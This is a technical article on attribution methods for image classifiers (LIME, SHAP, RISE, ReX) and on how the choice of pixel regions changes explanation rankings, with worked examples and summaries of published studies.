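# Averaging image explanations over random partitions

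## Pixel rankings and the regions they are built from

An image classifier, nowadays nearly always a neural network, takes a picture and returns a label such as "bus" or "starfish" without giving a reason. Some methods explain the label by giving higher scores to the pixels that mattered more for it. Many of these methods divide the picture into regions, hide some of them, and record how the output changes. The scores then depend partly on where the region boundaries fall, which is a problem because the boundaries come from the method, not the classifier. Averaging over random partitions reduces this dependence by repeating the procedure many times with newly drawn regions and taking the mean of the scores.

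### Scores, rankings and hidden pixels

A classifier computes a number, usually a probability, for each class, and the class with the largest number becomes the label. Here $f(x)$ denotes the number computed for image $x$ and the class being explained. An *attribution map* assigns one score to each pixel of $x$, and most tools display it as a heat map over the image. Sorting the pixels by score, from most to least important, gives a *ranking*.

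Such a map can show which part of an image led to a mistake. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) examined a photograph of several sheep for which ResNet50, a widely used network, had predicted a cow. Their map linked that prediction to a black sheep, and they suspect that the training data contained few black sheep.

A method with access to the network's internals can compute the scores from them. Black-box methods work without that access, often because it is unavailable. Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, point out that many networks in healthcare are proprietary and that such a system may reveal only its top label. Black-box methods therefore change the input and observe how the output changes. If the network's score for "bus" drops sharply when the front wheel is removed from the image, the wheel contributed to that score.

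A network needs a value for every pixel, so the method makes pixels "disappear" by overwriting them with a *mask value*, for example black, a mean colour, noise or a blurred copy of the original. The result is a *masked image*. There is no agreed mask value. *3D ReX* (2025), which extends one of these tools to brain scans, describes the choice as open to debate and dependent on the dataset, the task and the model.

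RISE, the method of Petsiuk and colleagues, runs the model on thousands of randomly masked copies of an image. A pixel's score is the model's average output over the copies in which that pixel stayed visible.

Testing every combination of visible and hidden pixels is infeasible. A common input size is 224 by 224, or 50,176 pixels, which gives $2^{50,176}$ different masked images, a number with about 15,100 digits. Hiding one pixel at a time would take only 50,176 queries, but it would reveal little because neighbouring pixels carry nearly the same information. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that slight changes, such as hiding scattered pixels at random, can alter the model's output considerably.

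Most methods group the pixels into regions and hide or show each region as a whole. The regions form a *partition*, meaning that they do not overlap and together cover every pixel. Many papers call them superpixels. Some methods compute the partition from the image's colours and edges, and this kind of partition is called a *segmentation*. Other methods draw the partition at random. Four regions allow only 16 combinations of hidden and visible regions, so a method can try them all. With 72 regions there are about $4.7 \times 10^{21}$ combinations, so a method has to sample them.

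### LIME

The best-known method of this kind is LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced for text and images alike. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, wrote out the image version exactly, with the default settings of the software:

1. **Segment.** An algorithm by the name of quickshift groups nearby pixels of similar colour into $d$ regions.
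2. **Mask.** For each new image LIME tosses a fair coin for every region. The region either stays as it is or turns into a flat patch of its own mean colour. The default is 1,000 masked images.
3. **Query.** The classifier processes each masked image, and LIME records the output $f$.
4. **Fit.** LIME fits a linear model that predicts the output from the list of visible regions: a constant, plus a coefficient $\beta_j$ for each region $j$ that is visible.

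The fit in the last step is weighted because LIME is meant to describe the classifier near the original picture. A masked image with a fraction $t$ of its regions hidden gets the weight $\exp\left(-(1-\sqrt{1-t})^2/2\nu^2\right)$, where $\nu$ is 0.25 by default. The original picture has weight 1, an image with half its regions hidden has weight about 0.50, and one with nine tenths hidden has weight about 0.02.

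The coefficient $\beta_j$ is the score of region $j$. Users typically see the five regions with the largest positive coefficients. In an attribution map, every pixel gets the coefficient of its region, so pixels within a region always tie. LIME never subdivides its regions, so it cannot show that only the left half of a region mattered.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that describing an image through regions has limits. Their example is a classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The tone covers the whole image, so no list of present and absent regions can express it.

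### The Shapley value

LIME's weights are a reasonable guess, and other weights would give different scores. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1951, is a more principled way to divide credit. It comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. In an image, the players are the regions and the winnings are the classifier's output. The calculation starts from a fully masked image and reveals the regions one by one. Each region gets credit for the change in output when it appears. That change depends on which regions are already visible, so the region's Shapley value is the average change over all possible orders.

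Let $F$ be the set of all $d$ regions, and let $x_S$ be the masked image that shows only the regions in $S$. The Shapley value of region $i$ is then

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[f(x_{S\cup\{i\}})-f(x_S)\bigr].$$

The bracket is what region $i$ adds when the regions in $S$ are already visible. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly those regions come before $i$.

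Suppose an image has two regions, A and B. The output is 0.1 with both hidden, 0.5 with only A visible, 0.2 with only B visible, and 0.9 with both visible. A adds 0.4 if it is revealed first and 0.7 if it is revealed second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.55. The same calculation gives 0.25 for B. The two values add up to 0.8, the difference between the output for the whole image and the output with both regions hidden.

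Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, combined this idea and LIME in a framework they named SHAP. They showed that, among all explanations that add up one number per feature, as LIME's do, only the Shapley values meet three conditions. The numbers must sum to the actual output. A feature that is missing from the input must get zero. If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its number must not fall. They also found the weights that make a LIME-style regression return Shapley values. Those weights are the same for a picture with one region visible as for a picture with one region hidden, whereas LIME's own weights are close to zero for the first.

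SHAP explanations of images usually use superpixels as features, as the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes. The uniqueness result for Shapley values applies to a given way of turning the image into features. Redrawing the regions creates a new set of players with its own unique Shapley values.

### Sufficient pixel sets

LIME and the Shapley value measure contributions. Another approach is to look for a *sufficient pixel set*, which keeps the original label when all other pixels carry the mask value. The set is *minimal* if no smaller part of it is sufficient. Chockler and colleagues define an explanation of a label as a minimal sufficient pixel set. In their photograph of a ladybird, the set their software found covers less than 1% of the image.

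A minimal explanation need not be the smallest one, and an image can have several. If an image keeps its label when pixel $a$ is visible, or when $b$ and $c$ are both visible, then $\{a\}$ and $\{b,c\}$ are both minimal, and neither is more correct than the other. This also happens with real photographs. For one picture of a bus, Chockler and colleagues found that the rear tyre was sufficient alone, and that the front tyre was sufficient together with a sliver of the rear one. Under this definition, the explanation is the empty set if the fully masked image happens to get the original label.

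Finding minimal sufficient sets of pixels exactly is infeasible for images of normal size. Even checking whether a given set is minimal and sufficient is co-NP-complete, so nobody expects an algorithm that is fast in all cases. The practical method starts from a fully masked image, reveals pixels in the order of a ranking, and stops when the classifier gives the original label again. The resulting set is sufficient, though it may include a few unnecessary pixels. A better ranking recovers the label with fewer pixels, so the size of the set also measures the ranking's quality.

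### Insertion and deletion curves

The other common measures come from Petsiuk and colleagues, who wanted a test that does not rely on human opinion. They argued that when a map is compared with a box someone drew around a car, it scores worse for highlighting the road, even if the network did rely on the road.

A *deletion curve* plots $f$ against the fraction of pixels removed, starting with the most important. If the ranking is good, the curve should drop quickly, leaving a small area underneath. An *insertion curve* plots $f$ as pixels are added to an empty canvas in the same order, and a good ranking should make it rise early and enclose a large area. The canvas can also affect $f$, since a classifier can mistake an oval patch of pixels on a plain background for a balloon. Petsiuk and colleagues therefore started insertion from a heavily blurred copy of the image. For deletion they used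 a constant colour, because classifiers are good at filling in small blurred patches.

Chockler and colleagues accept insertion but reject deletion as a test of explanations. Their ranking for a starfish photograph, which contains four separate sufficient pixel sets, scores a high 0.97 on insertion but a seemingly poor 0.32 on deletion. (They divide both curves by the classifier's confidence in the full picture, so the area under the insertion curve can exceed 1.) A bison photograph with a single important spot scores 0.1 on deletion. On their reading, the starfish keeps its label longer because there is more evidence to remove, not because the ranking is poor.

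The argument is convenient for the paper's own tool, which several competitors beat on deletion, but it seems right within its scope. Insertion rewards a ranking that completes one sufficient set before starting on the next, while deletion rewards one that damages all the sets at once. When an image has several such sets, these orders differ, so no ranking can be expected to do well on both.

### The averaging remedy

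Chockler, Kroening and Sun first averaged explanations over random partitions in *Compositional Explanations for Image Classifiers* (preprint, March 2021), which deals with partly hidden objects, such as a bus with a pedestrian in front of its middle. Their method divides the image into four regions, gives each a *responsibility* score from 0 to 1, and divides the regions that matter further. In this first version, a region's responsibility is 1 if hiding it alone changes the label, and is lower the more other regions must be hidden before hiding it makes a difference. They noticed that the first partition affects the final scores, and can do so even if the division continues down to single pixels, so they averaged the scores over many random first partitions.

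The revised version, *Explanations for Occluded Images*, went to ICCV, a large computer-vision conference, later that year. In it, Chockler, Kroening and Sun (2021) averaged over 50 partitions per image.

The names in the literature can be confusing. The preprint calls the tool CET. The conference paper calls the method DC-Causal, after DeepCover, an older tool that ranked pixels with a statistical technique for locating faults. The ReX project's *Background information* page lists the 2020 DeepCover paper as the first paper on ReX. The name ReX, short for Causal Responsibility eXplanations, was in use by the time *You Only Explain Once* (2023) appeared, and it is still used. The full account of ReX is the paper by Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in June 2026. That paper also redefines responsibility as a score that falls as more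 regions are needed together to keep the label. Other studies also use ReX as a component. *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (2025) compares how many pixels different classifiers need, and *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) applies ReX to medical images.

The dependence on the starting partition that led to averaging in ReX also affects LIME. Two segmentations of the same photograph can give different LIME results for the same classifier, and using more masked images will not make them agree. Garreau and Mardaoui proved that LIME's coefficients converge to fixed values as the number of masked images grows, but those values are for the regions chosen at the start. When two partitions give different rankings, this convergence does not establish which ranking describes the model.

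## Why the ranking changes with the regions

An example small enough to work out by hand shows how two partitions of the same image lead to different rankings.

### A strip of six pixels

In a small example, a classifier takes a strip of six pixels, numbered 1 to 6 from left to right, and keeps its label exactly when pixels 3 and 4 are both visible. A single cut divides the strip into two regions. The cut can fall in five places, and each partition allows only four masked images, so a method can test them all.

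The scores here follow the responsibility rule of Chockler and colleagues. A region's score is 1 divided by the size of the smallest minimal sufficient set of regions that contains it, or 0 if no such set contains it. The pixels of the region share the score equally.

Suppose the cut falls after pixel 2. The right region holds pixels 3 to 6 and keeps the label on its own, so it scores 1 and its four pixels get 1/4 each. The left region belongs to only one sufficient set, the whole strip, and that set is not minimal because the right region suffices alone. Pixels 1 and 2 therefore get 0. The other cuts work the same way:

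| Cut after pixel | Score of left region | Score of right region | Score per pixel | Top of the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 for pixel 1, 1/5 for the rest | 2 to 6 tie |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 for pixels 1 and 2, 1/4 for the rest | 3 to 6 tie |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/6 for every pixel | all tie |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 for pixels 1 to 4, 0 for the rest | 1 to 4 tie |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1/5 for pixels 1 to 5, 0 for pixel 6 | 1 to 5 tie |

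No cut singles out pixels 3 and 4 on its own, but the mean of the five maps ranks them first. The maps also disagree on the order of pixels 1 and 6, although neither pixel has any influence. Pixel 6 ranks above pixel 1 when the cut falls after pixel 1 or 2, and below it when the cut falls after pixel 4 or 5. The cut after pixel 3 falls between the two pixels that matter and gives no information.

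A second cut helps only if both cuts fall in the right places. Of the ten ways to place two cuts, only one, after pixels 2 and 4, puts exactly pixels 3 and 4 at the top of the ranking.

### One score for a whole region

The ties in the table arise because a method that hides and shows whole regions cannot measure differences within them. It needs a fixed rule for turning a region's score into pixel scores. LIME copies the region's coefficient to every pixel, while ReX divides the region's responsibility by the number of pixels.

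The ranking depends on how a region's score is assigned to its pixels. Suppose the two cuts in the strip fall after pixels 1 and 3, which gives the regions {1}, {2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}. The label depends on both the second and third regions, so each scores 1/2. Dividing each score by the number of pixels in the region gives 1/4 to pixels 2 and 3 and 1/6 to pixels 4, 5 and 6. Pixel 2 then ranks above pixel 4, even though pixel 2 has no influence on the label and pixel 4 is necessary for it. Copying the region's score to each of its pixels instead makes pixels 2 to 6 tie. Division favours pixels in small regions, while copying can give a high score to much of the map when a region is large.

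### Regions with mixed contents

A region can contain relevant and irrelevant pixels, or pixels that push the output in opposite directions. The effect is easiest to calculate for a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel value $x_u$ by a fixed weight $\lambda_u$ and adds up the results. Garreau and Mardaoui found that LIME's coefficient for region $j$ then converges to

$$\beta_j=\sum_{u\in J_j}\lambda_u\,(x_u-m_u),$$

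where $J_j$ is the set of pixels in the region and $m_u$ is the mask value at pixel $u$. The coefficient is the sum of what the individual pixels contribute.

If one object in a region raises the output by 0.4 and another lowers it by 0.3, the region gets 0.1, and both objects look almost irrelevant. If a boundary separated them, their regions would get 0.4 and −0.3. *LIMEcraft* (2021), which lets users select regions by hand, notes that LIME's automatic segmentation sometimes puts different objects into one region. It also describes LIME as particularly sensitive to image noise, because the segmentation depends on low-level features. Noise too weak to affect the classifier could still move a boundary and change the map.

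For a linear classifier with one fixed mask colour, mixing is the only reason the ranking changes with the regions. If two regions merge, their coefficients add up and every other region keeps its own. For neural networks, which are not linear, the partition also affects the scores in other ways.

### Masked images that never occur

A method can use the classifier's output only on the masked images that its partition allows. In the strip, the most informative masked image would show only pixels 3 and 4, but no single cut can produce it. With the cut after pixel 2, the two partly masked images show pixels 1 and 2 or pixels 3 to 6. With the cut after pixel 4, they show pixels 1 to 4 or pixels 5 and 6. The two partitions share only the complete strip and the fully masked strip, so their maps are computed from different sets of images.

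Chockler and colleagues use an example to explain why the starting partition affects their scores. A picture whose important pixels lie in the middle is divided into four quadrants. Each quadrant holds part of what the classifier needs, so all four get the same responsibility, and the scores don't show which part of the picture matters most. ReX then starts again from another partition.

LIME also gives an important object smaller coefficients when region boundaries cut through it. Garreau and Mardaoui analysed a detector that outputs 1 when every pixel of a fixed shape is bright enough, and 0 otherwise. If one region contains the whole shape, LIME gives that region a coefficient of 1. If the shape extends over $p$ regions and LIME weights its masked images almost equally, each region gets about $1/2^{p-1}$. Two regions get about a half each, even if one contains only a sliver of the shape,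 and four get about an eighth each. The four coefficients add up to only about a half, so an object cut into four pieces can rank below a less important object that lies inside one region.

The size of the regions also matters. In *SAM* (2020), Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen tested a method that slides a square patch over the image and records how much the output drops at each position. The patches overlap, so they do not form a partition, but they restrict the available masked images in the same way. For a tennis ball 84 pixels wide on a black canvas, patches of 5, 17 and 29 pixels gave blank maps because none hid enough of the ball to change the output much. For a ball 19 pixels wide, the highlighted square grew with the patch and became larger than the ball.

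In LIME, the partition can also determine the mask value, because a hidden region is filled with its own mean colour by default. Hiding a region of one uniform colour therefore has no effect, however much the classifier relies on it. In the formula for the linear classifier, $x_u-m_u$ is zero for every pixel in such a region. These defaults combine awkwardly, because segmentation algorithms group pixels of similar colour, and this kind of masking changes those regions least.

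### How grouping changes the credit

Grouping can also change the score of a region whose boundary doesn't change. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 when three equally large regions A, B and C are all visible, and 0 otherwise. When the regions are revealed one at a time, the last one gets the full credit of 1. Each region comes last in a third of the possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3.

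Merging A and B into one region leaves two players. Each comes last in half of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2. If A and B share their 1/2 equally, they get 1/4 each. C has gone from 1/3 to 1/2 and now ranks above them, although neither C nor the classifier has changed.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate regions | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| A and B merged | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

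Responsibility gives the same numbers here. The smallest sufficient set has three members before the merger and two after it, so each region's score rises from 1/3 to 1/2.

Zheng, Deng and Zhang (2023), in *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition*, explain such shifts by breaking the output down into joint effects. Some joint effects require every region in a set $S$ to be visible, and others require at least one of them. If $I(S)$ is the sum of both kinds for the set $S$, the Shapley value of region $i$ is

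$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\ni i}\frac{I(S)}{|S|}.$$

The regions that take part in a joint effect thus share it equally. The example has a single joint effect of size 1. Three regions share it before the merger and two share it afterwards, so C's share grows from 1/3 to 1/2. Likewise, if ten regions take part in one effect and two of them merge, the merged region gets 1/9, while the two had 1/5 between them.

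One possible repair is to count a merged region as two participants. Zheng and colleagues define a value for groups this way, and in the example it gives 2/3 to A and B together and 1/3 to C. But their value counts only effects that involve the whole group. If the classifier needs B and C but not A, the group of A and B gets 0, C still gets 1/2, and the remaining 1/2 is not assigned to any region. Zheng and colleagues regard this conflict between values for groups and values for single members as unavoidable.

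*Beyond Single-Feature Importance with ICECREAM* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion from the rule that Shapley values must add up to a fixed total. When a Shapley-based method groups variables, either the group's value is the sum of its members' values, so computing it adds nothing, or the values of the ungrouped variables have to change.

A grouping does no harm if the model treats the group as a unit. Zheng and colleagues test this by measuring what share of the joint effects involving a group's members involves the whole group. On artificial functions with known effects, the measure averaged 0.95 for groups that always acted together and 0.01 for groups that never did. When they applied it to the language model BERT-large on film reviews, "mesmerizing performances" scored 0.74, while "rivaling blair", which cuts the film title "Blair Witch" in two, scored 0.43. In an image, the equivalent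 of such a cut is a region boundary through the middle of an object. In principle the measure could identify good regions in advance, but it needs the model's output for every combination of inputs. The language tests used ten words per sentence, which gives 1,024 combinations, while an image with 50 regions has about $10^{15}$.

### Noise from sampling masks

A method that samples its masked images can also give different maps for the same partition. In LIME, changing the random seed changes the masks, which changes the outputs and the coefficients. Unlike the effects of the partition, this noise shrinks with more masked images.

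The noise can be large. Bansal and colleagues took 1,735 photographs from ImageNet and four classifiers, two of them ordinary networks and two trained to resist small disturbances of single pixels. They ran LIME with about 50 regions per image and compared the map from one seed with the maps from four others, using a similarity index that equals 1 for identical maps. According to the supplement to *SAM*, the average was 0.59 and 0.56 for the two ordinary networks, and 0.71 and 0.67 for the other two. A second index, which compares the edges in the maps, gave much higher values. Bansal and colleagues attribute this to the segmentation, which draws the same outlines into every map. Two maps can therefore look alike even if their scores differ.

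Bansal and colleagues also compared how much the seed and the number of regions affect LIME's mean insertion score over all the photographs. Changing the number of regions moved the score 130.5 times as much as changing the seed. That figure exaggerates the difference for a single image, because the effects of the seed largely cancel out in a mean over 1,735 photographs. If those effects are independent from image to image, averaging reduces them by a factor of about 42, the square root of 1,735. The number of regions would then still matter at least about three times as much as the seed for a typical photograph. Part of that difference may be noise, since a regression with more regions has more coefficients to estimate from the same number of masked images.

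The theory gives little guidance on how many masked images are enough. Garreau and Mardaoui's bound grows with the seventh power of the number of regions, and with LIME's default weights it contains a factor of $e^{64}$, or about $6\times10^{27}$. In *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, Pihlgren and Främling (2024) scored explanations by how much better the output holds up when the least important pixels are removed first than when the most important ones are. With at most 49 regions and randomly drawn masks, a LIME-style regression scored 6.8 points with 50 masked images, 24.1 with 400, and 25.8 with several thousand, so sampling more than a few hundred images added little. The low score with 50 images is expected, because a regression with 49 coefficients and a constant has as many parameters as images.

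### Comparisons of segmentations

The studies that compare segmentations directly differ in what they count as a good map. Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019) used human judgement in *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*. They trained a network to recognise malaria in images of blood cells (96% accuracy on test images) and ran LIME with four segmentation algorithms on 85 infected cells that the network classified correctly. For each cell, they compared LIME's most important region with the area people had marked as the sign of infection. They divided the area of overlap by the total area the two cover, so 1 means a perfect match.

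| Segmentation algorithm | Mean overlap | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Quickshift, LIME's default settings | 0.52 | 0.21 |
| Felzenszwalb | 0.86 | 0.18 |
| Quickshift, tuned | 0.89 | 0.06 |
| SLIC | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| Compact Watershed | 0.98 | 0.01 |

The network and the cells were the same in every row, so the differences come from the regions and any sampling noise from LIME. Tuning quickshift had a larger effect than switching between the tuned algorithms. The high values are less impressive because Schallner and colleagues tuned the settings to maximise this same overlap. The comparison also assumes that the network uses the same parts of the image as people do. A region that fits the parasite closely will score well whenever LIME selects it, whether or not the network used the whole parasite.

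Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, avoided that assumption by building a network for which they knew the relevant pixels. They set its weights by hand because training on artificial images would not have guaranteed that the network used the intended pixels. In one of their tests, a trained network reached 100% accuracy while ignoring some of the objects that were supposed to determine the answer. The hand-set network detects certain colours, counts the pixels of each, and returns the most frequent colour. Every pixel in the coloured patches matters equally, and the background does not matter.

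They scored each map from 0 to 1, combining the share of highlighted pixels that were relevant with the share of relevant pixels that were highlighted. LIME with the Felzenszwalb algorithm scored below 0.5, their threshold for passing. With quickshift it passed at 0.5 but failed at a stricter threshold of 0.6, and with Segment Anything, a large trained segmentation model, it passed at both. This is the cleanest evidence of how the three segmentations affect accuracy, because the correct answer does not depend on human opinion or on further masking. The images showed patches of plain colour on a plain background, so segmenting them by colour should have been easy.

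Pihlgren and Främling studied how much the partition matters compared with the rest of the method. They took five attribution methods apart and recombined the pieces into more than 300 procedures, which they ran on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with three networks. This took close to a billion model calls. They compared a 7 by 7 grid with SLIC, which groups nearby pixels of similar colour, and started SLIC from 49 centres so that the number of regions would be similar. They also tested smoothing, in which masking fades out towards the edge of a region and a pixel near a border gets a mixture of the scores of the regions around it.

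| Regions and pixel scores | Prediction difference | LIME | SHAP | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, one score per region | 14.9 | 15.0 | 14.6 | 15.8 |
| Grid, smoothed pixel scores | 16.5 | 16.8 | 16.7 | 17.8 |
| SLIC, one score per region | 17.1 | 17.4 | 17.5 | 18.0 |
| SLIC, smoothed pixel scores | 17.6 | 18.2 | 18.3 | 18.8 |

The column names refer only to the formulas that turn outputs into scores. The table omits the fifth formula, which was tested only with small numbers of masked images. Within a row, the best and worst formulas differ by about 1.2 points, while switching from the grid to SLIC adds 2.2 to 2.9 points when all pixels in a region share one score. Smoothing adds up to 2.1 points on the grid but at most 0.8 on SLIC, perhaps because SLIC's borders already follow the edges in the picture, leaving less to correct.

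Neither change is as large as the gain from using enough masked images, so the claim in the paper's title holds for the choice of formula but not for every other setting. The comparison also covers only fixed partitions. The original RISE shifts its grid by a random amount for each mask, but Pihlgren and Främling left this out because the other formulas could not use it.

### Identification codes in scanned documents

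Documents are harder to segment by colour because their structure consists of text and layout. Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026), in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, trained a ResNet-50 on RVL-CDIP, a collection of 400,000 scanned pages in 16 categories, and explained its decisions on invoices, budgets and forms. They ran LIME with quickshift, SLIC, regular grids, and boxes that text-recognition software drew around the text.

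| Regions | Agreement between runs | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.43 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| SLIC | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| 4 by 4 grid | 0.98 | 0.59 | 0.13 |
| Text boxes only | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| Text boxes and one background region | 0.88 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| Text boxes and a 30 by 10 grid | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.09 |

The agreement column measures sampling noise as the average rank correlation between LIME runs that use the same regions but different random masks. Agreement tends to fall as the number of regions rises. The 4 by 4 grid has the highest agreement, but it cannot locate anything smaller than a sixteenth of the page, so high agreement does not show that the regions suit the document.

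The insertion and deletion columns also call for caution, because Telnoff and colleagues restored and removed whole regions, so changing the regions changed the test as well as the ranking. Adding the background as one more region cut the insertion score from 0.76 to 0.18, although the text boxes were the same. Insertion can also be a poor guide to accuracy. Zhang and colleagues ranked attribution methods by insertion and by how well they matched the known answer in a hand-built network, and the correlation between the two rankings was 0.42. It fell to 0.02 when they made the network react unpredictably to unfamiliar colours, as trained networks may do with masked images.

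The identification codes printed on many of the pages are a more telling example. Earlier studies had found that networks trained on this collection often use the codes as a shortcut, and that covering the codes substantially lowers accuracy. Telnoff and colleagues checked 60 documents by hand. With text boxes, LIME ranked the code first in 15 of them. With SLIC, the code was among the top five regions in only 5 of those 15. In the other 10 its average rank was about 39, and in one case it was 71st. Someone who relied on the SLIC maps would probably have missed the shortcut in those 10 documents. The count is one-sided because it includes only documents where text boxes had put the code first, and leaves out any where only SLIC might have done so.

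Telnoff and colleagues think that SLIC dilutes the small code's importance by merging it with the surrounding background. But LIME does not divide a region's score among its pixels, so merging alone should not have this effect. Garreau and Mardaoui's result implies that a region containing the whole code and some irrelevant background should get the same coefficient as the code alone. The code's rank would fall if a region boundary cut through it, or if blacking out the background in its region moved the output in the opposite direction from blacking out the code. Sampling noise may also have contributed, since the SLIC runs agreed less well with one another than the runs with text boxes.

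## Scoring and refining one random partition

LIME never changes its regions, so a poor segmentation affects the whole map. ReX starts with four random rectangles instead of a segmentation, and divides them further where the label depends on them. Chockler and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph that ResNet50 labels "bus" even though a person stands in front of the middle of the bus.

### Four regions and fifteen combinations

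Four regions allow 15 combinations with at least one region visible. One of these is the complete photograph, whose label ReX already has, so Chockler and colleagues count 14 masked images to query. ReX's *mutant* module stores the combinations in a fixed list that starts with the single regions and so excludes the fully masked image.

A masked image passes if the classifier's top label is still "bus". The same region can appear in both passing and failing images, as *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* points out. In the bus photograph, a region containing just the front tyre would fail alone, but it could pass together with a region containing a sliver of the rear tyre.

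By default, this test doesn't depend on the classifier's confidence. An image passes if "bus" scores higher than any other class, whether its probability is 0.1 or 0.9. ReX's *Configuration* page lists a filter that rejects passing images whose confidence is below a chosen fraction of the original, and an option that weights responsibility by confidence. Both are off by default.

ReX starts with four regions for a practical reason: the masked images usually fit into a single batch for the classifier, whereas 16 regions would allow 65,535 combinations. Chockler and colleagues also argue that starting with more regions would add nothing, because refinement recreates the finer partition. But this is true only of the regions that ReX goes on to split, and a finer starting partition could reveal something in a region that the four-way split discards.

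### Two definitions of responsibility

ReX turns the passing and failing images into a responsibility score for each region. In the 2021 version by Chockler and colleagues, a region is decisive once hiding it changes the label. Let $k$ be the smallest number of other regions that ReX must hide first, where hiding those regions alone leaves the label unchanged. The region's responsibility is then

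$$r=\frac{1}{k+1}.$$

A region that is decisive from the start has $k=0$ and scores 1. A region that never becomes decisive scores 0.

The scores for the strip of six pixels use the 2026 definition, which gives each region a score of $1/|S|$, where $S$ is the smallest minimal sufficient set of regions that contains that region. This definition starts from the fully masked image instead of the complete one.

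Suppose the label requires both region A and region B. Hiding either one changes the label, so the older definition gives each a score of 1. The only minimal sufficient set contains both regions, so the newer definition gives each 1/2. If either region alone is enough, hiding one has no effect until the other is hidden too, so the older definition gives each 1/2, while the newer one gives each 1.

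| What keeps the label | 2021 definition | 2026 definition |
|---|---|---|
| A and B together | A and B: 1 | A and B: 1/2 |
| Either A or B | A and B: 1/2 | A and B: 1 |
| A alone, or B and C together | A, B and C: 1/2 | A: 1; B and C: 1/2 |
| A together with either B or C | A: 1; B and C: 1/2 | A, B and C: 1/2 |

Neither definition is more informative in general. If A alone is enough to produce the label, and so are B and C together, only the newer score separates A from the others. If the label requires A and at least one of B and C, only the older score separates A from the others.

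The older score applies the same idea in the opposite direction. It is also 1 divided by the size of a set, in this case the smallest set that contains the region and changes the label when hidden, with no smaller part of it doing the same. In an appendix, Chockler and colleagues prove that the newer score equals the degree of responsibility in the theory of actual causality, a formal account of what caused an outcome in a particular case. The proof takes the fully masked image as the actual situation and assumes that its label differs from the original image's.

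*Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and Kroening, 2023) defines responsibility as $1/k$, where $k$ is the size of the smallest cause of the label in the original image, including the pixel being scored. For independent pixels that can only be visible or masked, this is the older score, although the formula looks like the newer definition.

The choice of definition also affects how much a badly placed partition counts. Suppose the label requires an entire object. If one region contains the object, that region scores 1 under both definitions. If the object spans all four regions, the older definition gives each region 1, for a total of 4, while the newer one gives each 1/4, for a total of 1. Before any refinement, the older definition would give the most credit to the partitions that cut the object into the most pieces.

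The journal paper is inconsistent about which score it uses. Chockler and colleagues define responsibility in the newer way, and in their example two regions that the label requires together get 0.5 each. But their printed Algorithm 1 still computes $1/(k+1)$, where $k$ is the number of regions hidden in a passing image. The accompanying text adds the older condition that also hiding the scored region in that image must change the label. The two regions in the example would then get 1 each. If this condition were dropped, every region would get 1, because the complete image passes with nothing hidden.

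The definition and the example agree, so the pseudocode is probably left over from the earlier version. ReX's documentation also refers to the responsibility of a passing masked image, which fits the newer definition better.

### Splitting the regions that matter

If one region keeps the label by itself, ReX leaves everything outside that region masked, splits the region into four smaller rectangles, and tests their combinations in the same way. If one of the smaller rectangles keeps the label, ReX can split that one next.

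A combination of two regions is harder to refine. In an example from Chockler and colleagues, the evidence lies in the left half of the image, and the label requires both the upper-left and lower-left regions. If ReX masked the lower region while splitting the upper one, every masked image would fail and the search would end. ReX therefore keeps the lower region visible while it splits the upper one, and then does the reverse. The region that stays visible gets no additional responsibility in that step.

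Suppose the label depends on a small mark in each of the two regions. In the first round, each region scores 1/2. ReX then splits the upper region into quarters while the lower region stays fully visible. The quarter with the mark therefore keeps the label and scores 1 against the other three. The quarter with the mark in the lower region also scores 1 when ReX splits that region. A score from a later round thus measures what a part contributes when the rest of its combination is present, so it isn't directly comparable with a score from the first round.

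Keeping one region visible can also make ReX underestimate how much of the other is needed. The lower region may contain extra evidence that makes up for something missing from the upper one, and vice versa. ReX could then find a small part of each region that keeps the label when all of the other region is visible, even though the two small parts would not keep it together. The ranking can contain this error, but the final pixel set cannot, because ReX checks that the set as a whole keeps the label.

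The 2021 version's pseudocode refined each region with a score above 0 separately, whereas the 2026 pseudocode refines the passing combinations. The restriction to four regions helps because ReX never has to refine more than three regions together.

When the splitting ends, each region's score is divided equally among its pixels, so pixels in small regions get much higher values for the same score. If a region of 12 pixels has a score of 1, each pixel gets 1/12. With the same score, each pixel in a quarter of a 224 by 224 image, which has 12,544 pixels, would get about a thousandth as much. The map from one starting partition therefore depends mostly on where the search reached its smallest regions.

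### Following the smallest passing image

Several combinations usually pass at once. If one region is enough to keep the label and adding any of the other three doesn't change it, all eight combinations that contain that region pass. Refining all eight would mean splitting the same region repeatedly, each time with a different set of other regions.

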